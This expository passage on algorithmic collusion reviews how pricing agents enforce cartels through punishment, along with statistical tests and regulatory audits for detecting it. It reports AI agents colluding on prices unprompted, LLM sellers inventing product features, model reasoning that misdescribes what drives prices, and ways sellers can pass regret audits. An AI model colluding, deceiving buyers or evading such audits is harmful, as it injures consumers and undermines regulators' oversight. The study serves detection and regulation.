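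But B can avoid punishment altogether by counting its own points. If it posts Low whenever that would leave it below 8 points, it settles into one Low every three rounds, never sets off an alarm, and earns an extra 0.04 a round. Making the punishment shorter or longer doesn't change this gain. Only a stricter test would deter B, but it would also flag honest agents more often.

### Raising the threshold

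The agents could instead make alarms rarer. If they raise the limit from 8 points to 12, an honest agent reaches it about once every 1,650 rounds instead of every 254, and with ten-round punishments the pair's payoff rises from 0.60 to almost 0.62. But the test then takes 41 rounds instead of 23 to catch a B that posts Low with probability 0.4. Ten rounds of punishment still barely deter that B, but they no longer deter one that posts Low with probability 0.3, which would now take about 16 rounds.

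A higher threshold and a shorter punishment both reduce the losses from false alarms, but raising the threshold limits how short the punishment can be. To be deterred, an agent that is rarely caught must expect to lose more when it is caught.

### Punishing only the suspect

Two honest agents that both post Low lose a combined 0.64 a round. If A is the suspect and posts High while B posts Low, A earns nothing and B earns 1, so their combined loss is only 0.24 a round. The suspect loses 0.62 a round instead of 0.32, so the punishment can be about half as long.

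A has a reason to complete its punishment if refusing restarts it. Posting Low would earn A 0.3 immediately but delay its return to cooperation, worth about 0.6 a round, by at least one round.

Cartels have moved profits between members in a similar way. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) cites research on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members worked hard to share their sales figures and used sales to one another to transfer profits.

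This remedy is harder on an honest suspect, which bears the entire loss while its partner gains from the mistaken verdict. B would also gain 0.38 a round from accusing A falsely. B can't do so in the High/Low game, because the verdict depends only on A's public record, but where B handles the evidence, it has a reason to distort it.

When there are many agents, punishing suspects individually also allows a more lenient standard of proof. With 100 agents, keeping the chance of ever accusing an honest one to at most γ = 0.05 requires evidence of 2,000 against each suspect. Gauthier and colleagues call this approach conservative and also offer a procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accused agents who are honest. With N agents, the standard rule of this kind accuses the k agents with the most evidence against them if each has at least N/(kγ). It could therefore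 accuse ten of the 100 agents together once the evidence against each reached 200. If all ten post Low with probability 0.4 and the test is designed for that probability, the evidence reaches 200 about 22 rounds before it reaches 2,000.

In return, up to 5 per cent of accusations may be false on average. If the rule accused ten agents at a time, it could accuse up to one honest agent in every two groups, on average. That error rate may be tolerable when each suspect pays a small fine, but it makes no sense under grim trigger, where one false accusation ends cooperation for all 100 agents.

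### What people do when mistakes happen

Theorists have found that forgiving strategies do well when players make mistakes. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) shows that unforgiving strategies lose out to forgiving ones as players become very patient and mistakes very rare. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares grim trigger with limited retaliation in games where players revise their moves before a deadline. Limited retaliation lets players recover from occasional mistakes and still earn high payoffs.

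People seem to learn something similar. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's chosen move. The partner saw the resulting move but not the one the player had chosen, much as A sees B's Low but not the probability it came from. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In most sessions the computer reversed one move in eight, and cooperating gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what it cost the player.

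At the highest benefit, the researchers also tried lower error rates:

| Error rate | Cooperated straight after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing | Cooperated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Many players told the researchers that they had assumed a first defection was an error. Noise made players more lenient, but they were more lenient at the lower of the two error rates than at the higher one.

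Leniency also raised scores. The researchers estimated which strategies people used and simulated how each would do against that mix. With one move in eight reversed and the highest benefit from cooperation, grim trigger earned 24.0 points per game and always defecting earned 21.0. A version of grim trigger that punished only after three consecutive rounds with a defection earned 29.2, and a strategy that defected only after the partner defected twice in a row earned 29.7. But when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, cooperation was not an equilibrium and always defecting did best.

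The errors also reduced the incentive to cooperate. One simple strategy cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, so a defection leads to a single round of punishment. Without errors, it is an equilibrium when the benefit is 2.5 times the cost. With one move in eight reversed, it is an equilibrium only at the highest of the four benefits, essentially because cooperation is worth less when errors keep interrupting it.

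The strategy that waits for two defections scores highly but is never an equilibrium, because a partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating without being punished for intentional defections. A player that defected in the first round and then followed the strategy would have earned slightly more than anyone did, but the researchers found no one playing this way at the highest benefit. A program trained to maximise profit might learn to exploit such a weakness where people didn't. According to the entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's atlas of replications, other researchers successfully replicated the study in 2016.

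Aoyagi and colleagues varied what players could see while keeping expected payoffs the same. Some players saw each other's actual moves. Others saw signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time and were either public or private (visible only to the player receiving them). Cooperation rates were similar in all three cases. The most common cooperative strategies were all lenient when signals were noisy, while none were when players saw actual moves. Players were less forgiving with private signals than with public ones. In the published version (2019), the researchers conclude that these changes in strategy reduce how much noise harms efficiency.

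But players don't always adjust their retaliation as deterrence requires. When signals are poor, q − p is small, so each bad signal needs a stronger response to have the same deterrent effect. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2020), in *Accuracy and retaliation in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring*, found that many people played a generous form of tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move but sometimes forgives. Contrary to the theory, players did not tend to retaliate more when their signals were less accurate.

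### Penalties that grow with the evidence

Punishment can also scale with the strength of the evidence. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed such a penalty in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, for online marketplaces where language-model agents write the product listings. The agents often invent product features to win sales. The platform can't check their claims and sees only how many buyers complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

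Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1 that affects its sales. If a share D of its buyers complain, its reputation falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

and then gradually recovers. The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The platform ignores complaints up to τ, which it sets slightly above the rate that honest sellers receive. The factor 1 + λr makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less carefully. In the simulations λ is about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess of complaints as one with none. This addresses a problem like the running test's, where B can exploit a long clean record.

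Yang and colleagues simulated markets of 30 sellers over five rounds, using four language models and thirty sets of market conditions, and measured how much honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints:

| Penalty rule | Honest sellers' sales, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| Proportional to all complaints | 91% |
| Recent complaints weighted more heavily | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole history | 96% |
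| CUSUM | 96% |
| Graduated, but ignoring no complaints | 89% |
| Graduated, ignoring complaints up to τ | 100% |

The allowance for complaints protects honest sellers. Without it, the graduated penalty hurt them more than any other penalty did. The perfect score also depends on the platform knowing how often honest sellers receive complaints. An honest seller whose products attract unusually many mistaken complaints would still lose reputation.

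The allowance also gives dishonest sellers some room to lie. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller that lies just enough to stay at the limit causes consumer harm of 0.023, where harm is the share of buyers misled. That rises to 0.125 if mistaken complaints become four times as common. When the researchers told language models to exploit the allowance, the models lied too much, lost their reputations and caused harm of 0.24 to 0.35.

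The penalty alone hardly changed how often the models lied. They lied much less only when the software also responded to a fall in reputation by adding a note telling them to reconsider their last change. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, the share of invented features among those they added fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The formulas above assume that a cheat understands what it stands to lose, but these agents needed help connecting the penalty to their lying.

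### When agents punish the wrong player

Agents can punish falsely even without bad luck or poor evidence. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a public-goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of language models. Four agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every agent, so contributions benefited the group, but each agent did better by keeping its own tokens. In some games the agents then saw exactly what the others had contributed and could pay one token to take three from another agent.

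The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished higher contributors more, by 0.41 to 0.62 points for each extra token contributed. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters showed almost no pattern, and the largest, with 32 billion, punished low contributors more. Human free riders sometimes punish high contributors in revenge, but agents that received more punishment in one round did not hand out noticeably more in the next.

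If punishment falls mainly on cooperators, q − p is negative, and a longer or harsher punishment makes honesty even less attractive. In Teo's results, adding the punishment stage lowered final-round contributions for every model, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, whereas it raised them by about 12 in the human experiments used for comparison. This fits the prediction only loosely, because contributions fell slightly even for the largest model, which mostly punished the right agents.

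Teo treats the pattern of who punished whom as a secondary finding that needs replication, because it changed with model size and the wording of the instructions. The software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

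## Do present AI agents punish deviations?

Some do, but mostly by copying or undercutting a rival's latest price. The evidence comes from simulated markets, first with simple learning programs and more recently with language models.

### Punishment learned by trial and error

The early studies used Q-learning pricing agents without telling them to cooperate. Each agent keeps a table that estimates how much each price will earn, now and later, given the prices that it and its rival posted in the last round. It usually posts the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, then corrects the estimate for the price it posted.

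In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learning agents learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. In 2021 they put these agents in a market like Green and Porter's. The agents still colluded, but either overproduction or weak demand could set off a price war, so their learned strategy sometimes punished rivals that had not deviated.

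Several research groups have since argued that high prices can come from faulty learning instead. A Q-learning agent updates only its estimate for the price it posted. If a low price does badly while both agents are still experimenting, the agent may stop trying it and never discover that it would now earn more. Prices then stay high even though neither agent would punish a price cut.

Tran and Yu found a clear case of collusion without punishment in a simulated asset market, where two traders would profit jointly by trading less. Their Q-learning traders cut their trading by 86 per cent of the difference between the competitive and cartel levels. But when the researchers made one trader trade more, the other didn't react, and the first trader's profit rose. Traders that ignored future profits, and so had no reason to avoid punishment, held back even more. The traders stopped holding back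 when the researchers updated their estimates for every possible order in each round, not just the one placed.

### Language models enter the market

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer studied the question with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first posted in 2024. Their GPT-4 agents set prices in a game like Calvano and colleagues', and rewrote their notes and plans after each round. Prices rose above the competitive level with each wording of the instructions, but the wording affected how far they rose.

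Fish and colleagues had only indirect evidence of punishment. An agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and the agents wrote about avoiding price wars. The researchers also restarted agents with different plans to see how their prices changed.

The link between the two firms' prices is weak evidence of punishment, because a firm that cares only about this round's profit will also charge less when its rival does. Tran and Yu gave the same task to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but told it that future profits didn't count. Its price followed its rival's about twice as closely as GPT-4's had, even though it had no reason to punish.

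### Forcing one agent to cheat

A better test is to make an agent cheat and see what its rival does. Tran and Yu did this in a pricing game where each unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. They stopped a market partway through and copied it, including the agents' histories and the seeds for their random choices. In the copy, they made one firm cut its price by 10 per cent for one round, then let both versions continue. Apart from randomness in the model software, any difference between the rival's prices in the two versions is its response to the cut.

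They divided the rival's response by the size of the cut, so 1 means that the rival matched the cut in full. A rival that maximised only its current profit would score about 0.3 to 0.4, so they counted a response as punishment only if it was clearly larger. They also calculated whether the cheating firm gained or lost over the next several rounds, using a discount factor of 0.95. Unlike audits of regret (the profit an agent forgoes by not choosing better actions), this method requires a market that researchers can copy.

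The study included placebos, agents that could not be colluding because they traded alone or had instructions to ignore the future. If a placebo's prices are as high as the other agents' prices, collusion is probably not the reason those prices are high.

They also changed the currency, multiplying every cost and value by ten. This leaves any equilibrium, competitive or collusive, at the same point between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it can shift the relative position of prices set by an agent that favours particular numbers. In the original currency, the open model Qwen3-8B priced 86 per cent further above the competitive level than a monopolist would. In the new currency, it priced almost exactly at the monopoly level. Its rival barely responded to price cuts in either currency, so the apparently collusive prices came largely from a preference for particular numbers.

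Finally, they checked that the method detects punishment where it exists. They told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut with a round at the competitive price. It responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money.

Q-learning agents passed the same test in the pricing game. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, which made the rival's cut unprofitable. They also cut their price when the rival raised its own, as Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had reported in 2024. This is odd for a cartel, since a price rise takes no customers from the other firm. It is still compatible with the theory, because grim trigger punishes any departure from the agreed profile, and the running test of Capitaine and colleagues flags an agent that posts High too often. But it also suggests that these agents had learned to react to unfamiliar prices in general, not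 specifically to undercutting.

### Learning to be deterred, or to deter

Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that at first priced far above the monopoly level and did not respond to its rival. What it learned depended on its training partner.

When the agent trained against copies of itself, it learned to set its price about 0.50 above its cost whatever its rival did, which is close to competitive pricing.

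Another training partner played tit-for-tat, always posting the model's own previous price. Because the partner matched every cut one round later, the model learned to keep its price high. The researchers then paired the trained model with a copy of itself. Both posted 2.00, twice their cost, and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. But when one of them cut its price, the other did not respond, so the cut was profitable. In all three training runs, the model learned to avoid being punished but did not learn to punish a partner's price cuts.

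The last partner was a cheat that posted the monopoly price but, from the third round on, cut it by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. The model could stop the cheating for ten rounds by starting a price war, which meant posting a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheat's price. Instead, it learned to copy the cheat's last price. Paired with a copy of itself, it too settled at 2.00 and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, but now the copy matched a 10 per cent cut in full and the cut lost money.

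The two kinds of pair therefore charged the same price and earned almost the same profit, and only the forced price cut revealed that one kind was enforcing its price. Two firms that happened to use the same cheat-trained model could form a working cartel without either intending to.

Even then, enforcement was unreliable. The pair both kept a high price and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. With so few runs, the true share could be from 14 to 79 per cent. In three other runs the price was high but the cut was profitable, and in the last two the copies ended up charging about their cost or less.

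The threat is weak because copying is a mild punishment. A firm that cuts its price by 10 per cent from 2.00 gains 0.395 of a round's competitive profit, then loses 0.434 a round later when its rival copies the cut. If the two firms keep copying each other, the cut loses money only when β is above 0.395/0.434, or 0.91. Cuts of 5 per cent or less were profitable even in the first enforcing pair, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and a small cut moves the firms towards it.

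Copying also spreads mistakes. In one of the failed runs, an agent occasionally set its price at cost for no apparent reason. The other agent copied it, and they kept copying the low price back and forth. In 22 of 40 sessions, both then stayed at cost for most of the second half. Neither agent had a way to treat a single odd price as an accident, which a statistical test would have provided.

The model did not learn the price war in any of the nine runs, although it would have earned about 5 per cent more than copying. It tried the price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a cheat, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned to use it in 49 of 50 runs, but with about thirty times as much experience. When the researchers replaced one reply in ten with a price war and trained the model on the result, it learned the price war in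 all four runs, but in three of them it used it only in situations like those in training, such as the first few rounds of a session.

This failure is weak evidence about whether such models could learn a test-then-punish strategy. Starting the price war is costly because the agent must price below the competitive level, whereas agents in the strategies of Capitaine and colleagues punish only by returning to competitive play.

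### A language model that punishes without training

Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game without training them, only GPT-5.2 punished deviations. They used a December 2025 version, set to reason at length, and gave it the instructions from Fish and colleagues. When its rival cut its price by 10 per cent, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched 0.37 of it.

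GPT-5.2 did this only when future profits mattered. The researchers rebuilt one high-priced session with the same price history and written plans, but told the agents to maximise only the current round's profit. The response fell to 0.40, about what that goal alone would produce. The plans still included the rule to match price cuts, so that rule alone can't explain the difference.

GPT-5.2 rarely reached a cartel. In two of eight sessions, prices settled between the competitive and monopoly levels, where a cartel might set them. In another, both agents held a price so far above the monopoly level that they earned only 0.61 times the competitive profit. The other five sessions ended with low, falling or very unequal prices. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance.

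GPT-5.2 could defend a high price but seldom found one that suited both firms, a step that the theory takes for granted.

The researchers forced six more price cuts in each of the two cartel-like sessions, and the rival matched essentially every cut in full. In one session, both firms returned to their old price a round later in five of the six cases. A cut in that session would gain 0.18 of a round's competitive profit if the rival ignored it and lose 0.24 if the rival matched it for a single round, so one round of punishment was enough to make a cut unprofitable. The researchers had chosen these two sessions because of their prices, so the results don't show how GPT-5.2 usually behaves.

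| Agents | Price level (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Response per unit of a cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | No, as the price is already near the competitive level |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat (first run) | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
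| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 on average | 1.01 | Unclear |

### False alarms in a noisy market

In all of these pricing games, each agent sees exactly what its rival charged. In the asset market, Tran and Yu could hide the rival's actions. Each round, two traders privately learn an asset's value and place orders. The price depends on the total of their orders and other people's random orders. Larger orders move the price against both traders, so a cartel would trade less.

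The language models that traded without instructions to punish showed no sign of doing so. Of 140 tests, two found a statistically significant response, about as many as chance would produce.

The researchers also told pairs of Qwen3-8B traders to keep their orders small, and to trade heavily if the other trader had broken this agreement in either of the last two rounds. When the traders could see each other's orders, they clearly responded to a forced deviation. In another version, they saw only the total and were told to punish if the last round's total exceeded the agreed amount by more than 1, one standard deviation of the random orders.

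This is a hypothesis test with a high error rate. The random orders alone push the total past the limit in about 16 per cent of rounds, excluding those in which the asset is worth nothing. If one trader places its most profitable order instead of the agreed one, that rises only to about 33 per cent. In the notation of the previous section, p is about 0.16 and q is about 0.33, so cheating only doubles the risk of punishment that honest traders already face.

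The traders were supposed to order a combined 0.70 for each unit of the asset's value, but they ordered 0.97 even though nobody had forced a deviation. That is more than a third of the way to the competitive amount of 1.41. When the researchers did force a deviation, the response was too small to distinguish from zero, and deviating was profitable.

Another flaw is that the rule counts punishment as new cheating. Once both traders are punishing, their large orders push the total past the limit again about 61 per cent of the time, so one unlucky round can start a long run of punishments. Green and Porter's cartel avoids this by ignoring prices until the price war is over.

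Among the experiments described here, this one is closest to a test-then-punish strategy with noisy evidence, but the researchers wrote the test. A rule that added up evidence over many rounds would have made fewer mistakes.

### When the agents differ

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself or with a simple program. Real competitors may use different software and have different goals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports experiments with mixed pairs, using a language model based on DeepSeek-R1 in the same pricing game. The researchers told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents to use zero. They ran each pairing ten times:

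| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the language model | 1.78 | 21% |

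Differences between agents in patience, data and type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in model size hardly did. The larger model tended to set a stable price and the smaller one tended to follow it, but the pair took more than twice as long to settle as two models of the same size.

The result for data access fits the theory. If a rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, and never raises a false alarm, the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives a simple condition for collusion. For A and B, if both always post High, it becomes

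β ≥ 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4ρ).

The threshold is 0.43 if the rival notices every cut, 0.6 if it notices half of them and 0.88 if it notices one in ten.

But punishment doesn't easily explain the prices that remained. The same model predicts that collusion fails completely if either seller is short-sighted, yet prices stayed 10 per cent above the competitive level of 1.47. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. Under the demand formula, the most profitable reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, so the short-sighted agent could have made more immediate profit by charging less. In the run with unequal data, the better-informed seller undercut its rival round after round. The rival couldn't see this and kept its price at 1.60. Both prices stayed above 1.47 even though neither seller was enforcing them.

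The researchers measured prices and did not force deviations, so they can't distinguish enforcement from poor pricing. For example, when they checked their results with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and two short-sighted ones charged 1.05, barely above cost. Neither price maximizes the sellers' profits. Telling the patient pair to avoid collusion was enough to lower their price to 1.04.

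Adding more sellers also weakened collusion, but the published percentages overstate the effect. Three patient agents charged 2.00, four charged 1.63 and five charged 1.51. The published premiums over the competitive price are 36, 11 and 3 per cent, but all three are measured against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. Under the same demand formula, it is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, which makes the premiums about 46, 23 and 15 per cent.

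### What the agents write

Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose a price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the written reasoning of nine models with their actual pricing and found that the accuracy of the reasoning did not reliably indicate whether a model colluded. In markets with two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to monopoly profits. It stated its cooperative aims openly but often misdescribed what drove its prices. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately and also earned well above the competitive profit.

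Reading the reasoning could therefore have exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this would not work for every model. Reasoning can also suggest punishment that never happens. In the tests by Tran and Yu, some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never retaliated. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, also ranks an agent's own explanation below records that the agent doesn't control. Actions are better evidence than reasoning, provided that someone can see how rivals respond to a deviation.

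### How close is this to test-then-punish?

The experiments support the basic idea that an agent's expected reaction can make cheating unprofitable. GPT-5.2 comes closest to the theory, since it punishes only when the future matters. But none of these studies shows agents running a sequential test on one another or cooperating through an agreed random profile.

The Q-learning agents in the pricing game couldn't run such a test, because they remember only the last round's prices. The trained language models could see eight rounds but mostly copied the latest price. GPT-5.2 could see up to 100 rounds and kept notes, which is enough to maintain a running total of evidence. One of its plans resembled a simple test. Under this plan, the agent would match any rival price below 2.55 and return to 2.56 only after the rival had stayed at 2.55 or above for two rounds. The plan has a threshold and a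 condition for ending the punishment, but it uses only the latest prices.

GPT-5.2 also had little need for statistics to detect a deviation. In the sessions where prices settled, they moved by no more than two cents, so a 10 per cent cut was unmistakable. The problem Capitaine and colleagues address arises only when honest behaviour varies.

However, the forced-deviation method would probably miss a test-then-punish strategy. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their one-round deviations may not reveal a strategy that punishes only large or persistent cheating. Suppose they copied the High/Low market after 100 honest rounds and made B post a single Low. A's evidence against B would still be far below 40, so A would carry on as before and they would find no enforcement. They would have to make B post Low about 21 times in a row to provoke A.

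## What can an outside observer infer from actions alone?

Tran and Yu could force a price cut because they ran the market themselves. A competition authority usually has only a record of what the sellers did, plus whatever it knows about their costs and customers. The methods below are ordered from those that require the most knowledge of the market to those that require little more than prices. The last method also requires access to the pricing software.

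### When the observer knows the payoffs

Gauthier and colleagues' equilibrium test needs the whole payoff table. For each round, it subtracts what another action would have earned from what the agent earned. The difference is −0.3 whenever A posts High and the alternative is Low. In a Nash equilibrium, these differences can't be negative on average.

The observer bets against equilibrium, much as A bets against B's honesty, and after each round multiplies the evidence by

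1 − λ × difference,

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1. The best stake depends on how far the agents are from equilibrium, which the observer doesn't know, so it averages the evidence over all possible stakes. It keeps a separate total for every agent and every alternative action. It rejects equilibrium when any total reaches the number of actions, summed over all agents, divided by the accepted risk of a false alarm. A and B have two actions each, so with a 5 per cent risk the threshold b is 4/0.05, or 80.

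Suppose some agent could gain at least η a round on average by switching to a fixed alternative. Gauthier and colleagues proved that the average detection time is then at most

12 × (ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5)/η².

Under the 0.8 profile, η is 0.24, which gives a limit of about 1,600 rounds. The test is about fifty times faster than that in this game. Each High raises the evidence for switching to Low, and a Low leaves it unchanged, so the evidence passes 80 at an agent's 24th High, which takes about 30 rounds if the agent posts High 80 per cent of the time. The limit is higher because it must also cover games in which the differences vary widely from round to round.

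Gauthier and colleagues tried the test on a two-player game with two much weaker departures from equilibrium, each worth about 0.033 a round. In all 300 runs, the version that controls the false discovery rate raised the alarm at least as early as the stricter version.

They also studied games whose state changes as the players move, such as a small simulated football match. They didn't test for equilibrium in these games, because the observer would need to know how the rest of the game would have gone after a different move. Instead, they tested whether players followed a policy the observer already knew, which is closer to the agents' test than to the outsider's. Detection time grew in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the size of the deviation, even when the observer didn't know ε in advance.

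The same difficulty arises with a cartel. To judge whether A would gain in the long run from cutting its price, an observer must know how B would react, which the test for equilibrium leaves out by design. Two agents that keep posting High to avoid punishment therefore fail the test after 24 rounds, as does an agent that always posts High because of a programming error.

Even a competing agent will eventually fail the test if it makes occasional mistakes. If it accidentally posts High instead of Low once in a hundred rounds, the evidence reaches 80 after about 2,400 rounds. This isn't a false alarm in the statistical sense, because an agent that makes such mistakes is not playing an exact equilibrium. Gauthier and colleagues also cover approximate equilibria, which would let an observer overlook small average losses, but someone has to decide how large a loss to overlook.

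### When the observer doesn't know the costs

An authority rarely knows a seller's costs, and without them it can't calculate how much profit the seller gave up. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only a range that must contain the cost. In each round, the seller's software logs the probabilities with which it chose among its possible prices, the price it drew, and the quantity sold.

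The audit estimates the seller's calibrated regret, which is the most the seller could have gained per round, on average, by following a fixed rule of the form "whenever you posted this price, post that one instead", with a separate replacement for each price. If a seller responds well to its market, its calibrated regret shrinks towards zero as it learns. Hartline and colleagues treat such a seller as not colluding, whatever its rivals do.

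Testing a separate replacement for each posted price matters when sellers have private information. In an example with two sellers, the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who don't value either product highly. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as Seller 2. No single price would have earned Seller 1 more, so a comparison with fixed prices doesn't detect a problem. Calibrated regret does, because Seller 1 would have earned more by posting 0.60 whenever it posted 0.66.

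Gauthier and colleagues' basic test also compares an agent's play with one fixed alternative at a time, so it would miss Seller 1's conduct even if the observer knew every payoff. They extend their framework to correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on private signals. Calibrated regret corresponds to this equilibrium concept.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found that comparing sellers' profits with what fixed prices would have earned can fail to detect collusion, even when nobody has private information. They constructed a market in which one seller steers a rival that uses a standard type of learning algorithm into prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any equilibrium of the one-round game, and neither has regret relative to any fixed price.

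The authority doesn't know the seller's cost, so it calculates the regret for every cost in the range and uses the lowest regret. If the lowest regret is small, the seller's conduct is plausibly non-collusive, because its prices would be sensible under at least one believable cost.

### How much data the audit needs

The seller's log records sales only at the prices the seller posted. To estimate sales at other prices, the audit divides each round's sales by the probability that the software would post that round's price. If the software posts a price with probability 0.1 and sells one unit, the audit counts ten units at that price for the round and zero at all the others. These counts are right on average but very noisy, especially for rarely posted prices.

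Let k be the number of possible prices, w the smallest probability with which the seller posts any of them, r the regret that the authority will tolerate and α the permitted risk of error. If the highest price is 1, a sufficient number of rounds is

2 ln(2k²/α) × (k/r)² × (1/w + 1)².

With ten prices, w = r = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 170 billion. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and an audit might work with far less. But Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and say the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

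In the original audit, the seller must post every possible price with some probability in every round. Software that doesn't do this can occasionally pick a price at random, which slightly reduces its profit. The refined audit drops this requirement and instead assumes the worst case for any price the seller never tries, which is that it would sell as much as the nearest lower price the seller did try, or the maximum possible amount if it tried no lower price.

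A seller that never experiments will therefore fail the audit, even if its price is exactly right. In the two-seller market above, a seller that always posts the competitive price of 0.50 makes about 0.40 sales per round. The audit assumes it would sell as much at 0.95, and so assigns it a regret of at least 0.18 per round. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they put the burden of proof on the seller.

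### Which high prices still pass

According to Hartline and colleagues, sellers can keep prices above the competitive level and still pass the test by either acting as if their costs were higher than they are or ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

Without any instruction to deceive, software can learn prices that look more competitive when its costs are assumed to be higher than they are. A 2025 study simulated two Q-learning sellers over a million rounds, giving the software their true costs of 0.1 and 0.2. In most of 100 runs, they settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An authority that tolerated regret of up to 0.006 would catch the seller if it knew the true cost, but would clear it if it had to allow for a cost of 0.3.

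Under the simulation's demand formula, the most profitable reply to a price of 0.65 for a seller with a cost of 0.26 is exactly 0.60. The first seller's prices are therefore what an honest but less efficient firm would choose, and an observer cannot tell the two apart from any amount of pricing data.

The study compares raw estimates of regret with the threshold, whereas the full audit adds a safety margin for noise. With so little experimentation, the audit's formula would still give a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, so every seller would fail, honest or not. Even unlimited data would not solve the problem of unknown costs, because the exact regret follows the same pattern as the estimate.

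Sellers can also collude by coordinating which prices they post together, while each seller's own prices look competitive. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) reports that neither tests of price levels nor audits of regret detect this kind of collusion.

### When the observer has only bids

In a procurement auction, the lowest bid usually wins the contract. An observer who sees all the bids knows who would have won if one firm had bid differently, without having to estimate demand from experiments. The observer still doesn't know the firms' costs, but some bidding patterns make no sense for a competing firm, whatever its costs are.

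*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found that in Japan there were generally surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bid. Suppose a firm bids 100 and wins 20 per cent of its auctions, and would still win 19.9 per cent if it bid 101. Raising its bid would increase its average revenue per auction from 20 to 20.1 and give it slightly less work. The firm would gain whatever its costs were, so a competing firm should not leave such a gap.

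The firms here reveal themselves by passing up a higher bid, whereas an agent in the High/Low game does so by passing up a lower price. A gap above the winning bid is consistent with a cartel that chose the winner in advance and told the others to lose. Chassang and colleagues turned this pattern into tests that allow firms' costs and information to vary in almost any way over time. The tests use the bids to calculate the smallest share of auctions that must have been noncompetitive to produce the observed pattern.

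*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes two related tests that use near-ties. In some Japanese auctions, all the firms had to bid again if no first-round bid fell below a secret limit. If the firms were competing, one that was barely ahead in the first round should lose its lead about half the time. In data from 2003 to 2005, the lowest bidder stayed lowest more than 95 per cent of the time, however close the first round had been. When the second- and third-lowest bidders were close, they swapped places about half the time. A large cost advantage could explain why the lowest bidder stayed lowest, but not when it had almost tied with the next firm.

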